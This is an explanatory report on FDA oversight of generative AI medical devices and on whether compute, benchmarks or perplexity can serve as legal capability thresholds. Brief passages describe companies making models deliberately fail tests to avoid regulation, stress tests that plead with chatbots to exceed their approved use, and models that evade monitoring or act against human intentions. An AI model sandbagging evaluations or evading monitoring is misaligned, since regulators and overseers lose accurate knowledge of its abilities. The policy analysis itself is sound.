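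This design let the company use the 510(k) route, which depends on equivalence to an existing device. UpDoc compared its product with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with a keypad. Both products calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, so the FDA accepted that they had the same intended use. It treated chat and voice as new ways of entering data. The FDA placed UpDoc's product in an existing class II category, the "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which also covers drug-dose calculators.

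The company did no clinical testing for the application. It submitted software and cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and professionals could use the app safely. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a change plan of the kind Congress authorised in 2022. The plan lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin or accept data from new glucose monitors, but requires the dose calculation to stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

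*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, concludes that the main danger is now that the language model will extract the wrong facts from what a patient says, rather than that it will invent a dose. If a patient says, "I took twelve last night, or maybe that was Tuesday," the model might extract the wrong number, and the calculator, though working correctly, would use it. The FDA's decision summary does not report how often this happens.

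Narrowing the function made UpDoc testable but excluded most of what people ask a chatbot. The parent of a diabetic child couldn't use UpDoc for the child, because it is only for adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

In June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced that it had FDA clearance for the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Yet in September MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A government spokesperson told the outlet that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also found no sign that the FDA had authorised such a device.

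In June, Innolitics wasn't sure whether UpDoc's announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, links the announcement to the December clearance. In August, Innolitics also cited that clearance as one for a function that uses a language model.

The two accounts can both be true, because the FDA uses "generative AI-enabled" narrowly. For its 2024 meeting, the FDA defined such a device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's main output is a dose, which comes from the professional's rules, and a patient can enter the same data by keypad. The FDA could reasonably treat the language model as part of the interface. It hasn't publicly given this explanation, though, and its documents on UpDoc refer only to a "Conversation Service", never to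 a language model.

Other companies are using generative AI close to the limit of what the FDA regulates. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a feature in 2024 that writes personal wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no FDA review. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status, which isn't permission to sell, to several generative tools, including one that drafts chest X-ray reports.

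### The risk grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers products that can't avoid the problem the way UpDoc did. It starts with a grid for judging risk by what the software does and how much depends on it. The international grid of 2014 used the same two factors, but the new one also has categories for software that acts by itself.

One axis has four steps, as Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists them. Software may give information without directing anyone, direct a person to do something, act under a professional's supervision, or act with full autonomy. The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces some of the FDA's examples, three of which would sit roughly here:

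| Function | What the software does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Directs an action | Limited |
| Tells a patient how to adjust background insulin | Directs an action | Severe |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself | Acts autonomously | Severe |

If the chatbot is a device, its answer to the parent belongs in the second row. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't change its row, because the FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance. A patient or parent usually can't tell whether a dose is wrong, so the FDA might place the function higher on the scale of consequences than the same function offered to doctors. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since one that begins with an explanation of insulin can end with an instruction to inject it.

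Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering the harm from too many referrals as well as too few. Too many can lead to unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust in the warnings, so sending everyone to hospital would not be a safe default for a developer.

Lenz compares the grid's two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on device risk, because an error is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the software. But the grid leaves out how often the software makes errors. UpDoc and a general chatbot would probably both fall in the second row, although UpDoc calculates its dose by fixed rules and the chatbot generates a new answer each time. Testing would have to show how their error rates differ.

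### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as accepting that generative devices may have too many of both for this to be practical. The agency proposes to borrow from medical training instead. Doctors pass exams, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, without being tested on every patient they might meet.

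A company would first run its device through standard tests, or benchmarks, which don't involve treating patients. The FDA lists ten things the benchmarks could measure. Three concern safety, including whether the device recognises an emergency and stays within its scope. Four concern clinical skill, two concern reliability across different wordings and patient groups, and the last concerns agents. The company would test the finished product, with its filters and instructions, because the model alone may behave quite differently.

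For an insulin product, testers might ask the same question in twenty wordings, enter an impossible blood sugar reading, or plead with the chatbot to go beyond its approved use. In 2024, Weissman and colleagues similarly tested two models with requests for help from a "desperate intern." The FDA's proposal would also count refusing too often as a failure, but the 2024 experiment didn't measure excessive refusals.

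Because good test results may not carry over to real care, the FDA would then want some confirmation in more realistic conditions. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Run the device on records of past patients.
2. Run it alongside real care, but hide its answers from doctors and patients.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
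5. Run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

A low-risk device might stop at the first or second method. The FDA asks how many cases each would need, and the answer matters a great deal for rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gets through 300 test conversations without a dangerous answer. If it really gave dangerous answers 1% of the time, its chance of doing so well would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

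so the test rules out a rate much above 1%, with the usual 95% confidence. In 100,000 conversations with patients, a 1% rate would still mean about 1,000 dangerous answers. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean conversations, and even that result holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a good answer when more than one is possible. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights points out that it's unclear how such a standard would fit with legal liability. A patient harmed by a bad answer may not accept that an average doctor would have done no better.

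Experts would score the answers, and they would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same condition to a language model used as the expert. Using a model would make large tests much cheaper, since a company could have people grade 1,000 answers and use those grades to check the model, which would grade the rest. Innolitics strongly favours grading with models, but it also sells this kind of testing.

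An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because a doctor who answers one insulin question well will probably answer a close variant well too. The insulin tests by Healey and colleagues showed that this doesn't hold for chatbots, so a competency test for software needs far more variants of each question than a medical exam does. The FDA's reliability tests at least allow for this.

The method still depends on intended use, because a company would choose the relevant tests according to its device's purpose and risk. The maker of a depression chatbot can work out which tests to include, but for "an assistant for everyday tasks" there would be no obvious point at which to stop adding them.

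### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might watch for declining performance, repeat the benchmarks at intervals and have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do part of the supervision.

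There is a good argument for monitoring medical AI after it is sold. A study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of people, and the model may have changed by the time patients use it. Innolitics argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted and that the cost of studies before sale can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring also suits chatbots because they can record every conversation.

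But some errors would reach patients before the company found them, and conversation records don't show what happened next. If a parent follows bad dosing advice and the child's blood sugar drops dangerously overnight, the company sees only that the parent stopped typing. Reviewers might spot the error if their sample included that conversation. The trade therefore seems much safer for tools used in hospitals, where staff record what happens to patients, than for those used at home.

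Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the emphasis on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that nobody has settled who is responsible for it. Owens thinks companies should keep their products working well but says they don't always do so. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Its existing guidance allows later data to answer some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. Some of the monitoring might also require new legal powers.

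The FDA has begun a pilot scheme called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real patients without the usual authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent, which is close to the hypothetical product that the FDA's advisory committee discussed.

### Models made by someone else

Monitoring also has to catch changes that the device's maker didn't make. If a company builds a therapy chatbot on another developer's model, that developer may update the model overnight. The FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could help the company detect and respond to such updates. In the simplest case, the contract would let the company keep using the old version until it had repeated its tests on the new one.

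The company may also know too little about the model to explain its device to the FDA. The agency proposes a "master file", which the model's developer could submit voluntarily and in confidence. It might describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the notice the developer promises to give before an update. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, without seeing the confidential information in it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that this resembles the files that gel capsule makers submit for use in drug applications.

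A file wouldn't authorise the model for any use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

The scheme's weak point is that it is voluntary. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A capsule maker depends on drug companies for its sales, whereas medical devices are probably a tiny part of a large AI company's business. In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act already requires model providers to disclose some information to companies that build on their models, though it wasn't written with medical evidence in mind.

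Agents make these problems worse because an error in one step can pass into the next. An agent that misreads a glucose chart might then raise the insulin dose and order more insulin from a pharmacy. The FDA's proposed test for agents would check whether they stay within safe limits, detect when a tool has failed and wait for a person before doing anything irreversible. The agency doesn't propose separate rules for agents, but it asks whether they need further evaluation and oversight.

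### What the proposal leaves open

The paper's largest omission is that it does not explain which generative functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises the FDA for this. A company could place its chatbot on the grid and still not know whether it had to submit anything to the FDA.

Covington also finds that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The second gap could cause trouble because a function that directs a patient's insulin dose looks high-risk on the grid, yet UpDoc is in class II and the FDA authorized it without a clinical trial. Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't explain how to write requirements for what a product must do when its outputs vary. Developers normally set these requirements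 before they choose a pass mark.

The FDA invited comments on its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* until 19 October. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more FDA oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even when their makers don't market them for health.

Formal guidance may be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow, according to Covington. In the meantime the agency made policy one product at a time, accepting the first change plans in 2020, well before Congress wrote them into law. If it does the same again, developers will learn what the FDA accepts mainly from clearances like UpDoc's, which favour products that keep the language model out of the medical decision.

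## Whether computing power and test scores measure capability well enough for law

Laws on AI models often have to classify a model before anyone can test it, because some of the duties they impose begin during training. They therefore rely on training compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Such a threshold is useful only if models above it are generally more capable than models below it, which has been less reliably true since 2024.

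### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler made the first full case for compute thresholds in 2024. They started from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, or average error when predicting text. More compute brings lower loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Each step is only a tendency, so Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

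Supporters of compute thresholds prefer training compute to better proxies for capability because it is practical to use. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, at almost no cost. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so a threshold exempts most small developers.

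Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that compute thresholds are popular mainly because they make it easy to identify possibly dangerous systems in advance.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for laws to use a fixed compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker calling these thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds can do when used only as a filter, and had misdescribed the existing laws.

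They recommended counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute. But they also cited estimates that work after pretraining, which may barely register in a compute count, could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold.

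### Leading models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes training after the first stage. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the company said only "most".

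If the smaller Claude models were trained with less computing power than the threshold, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But a competitor that matched those smaller models with as little computing power, and never trained anything bigger, would have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If that is right, a model that used to take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train would now take 10^26. Both American laws cover only models above 10^26 FLOP, so a model with the same capability would fall outside them without anyone trying to evade the law. Heim and Koessler had expected efficiency to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, but a threefold gain in one year would be faster than that.

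EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that the threshold would cover too much. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models and would burden smaller developers. Sacks's and Anthropic's figures differ tenfold. They may have had different models in mind, but the gap is awkward for a measure that outsiders are supposed to be able to check.

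Sacks is right that a low compute threshold covers more models every year. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which is tenfold in roughly 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with more models crossing each threshold every year than the year before.

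A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models while missing efficiently trained ones. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the efficiently trained ones.

### Capability that the count misses

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On this index, GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as leading models improve in an average year. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a law that used compute to measure capability would wrongly rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

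Much of the difference between such models comes from reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code. Developers have used it to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's figures, the best reasoning models rose from 136.6 points in September 2024 (o1-mini) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5), while non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the general acceleration to April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to these methods. That timing is consistent with reinforcement learning contributing to the acceleration, but doesn't prove it was the only cause.

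A law can count the operations that a developer spends on reinforcement learning, as the EU AI Act does, but it can't easily count those spent on answering users. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model below a training threshold might equal one above it if its users let it reason for longer. These gains can run out. If a model at GPT-4's level were given 100,000 times the usual computation for an answer, it might not be able to use most of it. But where the gains continue, a threshold that included this computation would depend on how people use the model, and compute thresholds were attractive because they avoided that dependence. The same chatbot might be below the threshold while it wrote a birthday poem and above it while it spent an hour on a chemistry problem.

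Distillation is another way round the count. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens that a much larger model has written:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is just under the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. The larger model also had to write the text, at about two operations per parameter for each token. With 400 billion parameters, that comes to

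2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If regulators count this work as well, the total is about 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The small model won't match its teacher at everything, but it may come close on the tasks that the training text covers. The total excludes the teacher's original training run, even though the small model depends on it.

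### Test scores as a legal line

An alternative to measuring computing power is to test what a model can do. The EU AI Act already lists benchmark results as evidence of high-impact capabilities, but it sets no pass mark. The history of one well-known benchmark shows why a pass mark would be hard to write into law.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting their scores. A legal threshold of 85% would have singled out GPT-4 in 2023 but separated almost no models two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has memorised the wrong answers in the answer key. A threshold of 95% would mainly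 have caught models that had done so.

An index built from many tests stays useful longer than a single test because its makers can add harder tests. But its scores are estimates. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.34 to 148.51. If a law set a threshold at 147, o3 would exceed it by 0.06 points, and OpenAI could fairly argue that the measurement doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on.

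A legal threshold based on test scores would also give companies a reason to want low scores. Companies now want high scores to advertise, but to avoid legal duties, a company might test a model without its usual tools or train it to fail certain questions. Regulators would need to run the tests themselves or appoint an independent tester, and write new questions as models learned the old ones.

A general score also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is in a particular use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is highly capable, but it failed about a third of the basic insulin questions in Healey and colleagues' test. A model can also be poor at general exams and good at designing proteins. For a rule about weapons or hacking, tests of those abilities would be far more relevant than an average score.

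### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure between compute and test scores. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

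Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, give the formal definition, the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood of a sequence. A short example is easier to follow. Suppose a model reads a text of four tokens and, before seeing each one, gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. Perplexity is the fourth root of 256, because there are four tokens:

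256^(1/4) = 4

The model's perplexity of 4 means it was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The product is 1/32, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 32, about 2.4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that scaling laws describe. For these two models it is about 1.39 and 0.87.

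OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code excluded from their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

These steps look small, but they are now coming faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. If a legislature spent two years agreeing on a number, the leading models would probably already be past it. The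 acceleration may be partly a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations, the compute count falls by nine tenths but the perplexity stays the same. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in comments collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In the same collection, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a good objection, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A legal limit of 0.70 would be precise, but nobody could say beforehand which abilities it would cover.

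### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models by their loss and by their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese article on the exchange, reproduces the figures:

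| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with hardly any change in loss.

Kaplan also objects, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, even though the model could be brilliant in every other respect. An auditor would notice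 this trick at once, but subtler versions may be hard to tell from ordinary engineering.

A developer's choice of tokens can change a model's perplexity without changing how well it predicts text. Suppose a model gives the word "unhappiness" a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the developer splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4, although the model predicts the word as well as before. Taylor and McCoy propose a way to correct for this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text for all the companies, but they would still want technical auditors to read the training code.

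Kaplan's last concern is that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would remain under a cap on perplexity. Among downloadable reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, or to a world where companies have no other way to improve.

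Kaplan wants developers to track three other things alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to reduce to a number that two rival companies would accept. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants monitoring and the share of development work that AI does to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

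Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit because it would slow development somewhat and companies could amend it later. They worry more that companies under a cap would keep finding better training methods without applying them, so capabilities could jump if one company broke the agreement or someone stole the methods. They also note that Pachocki didn't say who would judge compliance. Companies can perhaps leave that open in a voluntary agreement, but a statute has to specify who decides.

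### Choosing among imperfect measures

Regulators can also designate models case by case, as the EU allows for models below its compute threshold. This lets them consider how many people use a model, but it is slow, and a company can't predict the result from a single number.

| Measure | Cost | When it is available | How a company could avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very low | Before training | Distillation and more efficient training | Gains from better methods and longer reasoning |
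| Benchmark scores | High, since tests wear out | After training | Deliberately poor results | Dangers that no test covers |
| Perplexity | Low, apart from auditing | From pretraining onwards | Small changes to tokens or training | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Case-by-case designation | High for each model | Usually after release | Withholding information | Models that officials haven't noticed |

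Hooker correctly predicted that compute would become a worse guide to capability, and it did within about two years. This weakens a rule that assigns duties by compute alone more than it weakens Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a filter. A filter can tolerate some false alarms because a provider can contest them with test results, as the EU allows. But a model that the filter misses gets no further review unless officials have the power to add it. A fairly low compute threshold, with exemptions for harmless models and a power to add dangerous ones, therefore seems safer than a high threshold with neither.

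Perplexity, if measured independently, could improve such a filter by showing which models had gained most from efficient training. Benchmarks would be more useful in the arguments after a model triggers the filter than as the trigger itself. The arrangement would still need a lot of staff. If 165 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, the AI Office will have to decide which of them deserve close attention, and the compute figure won't help much.
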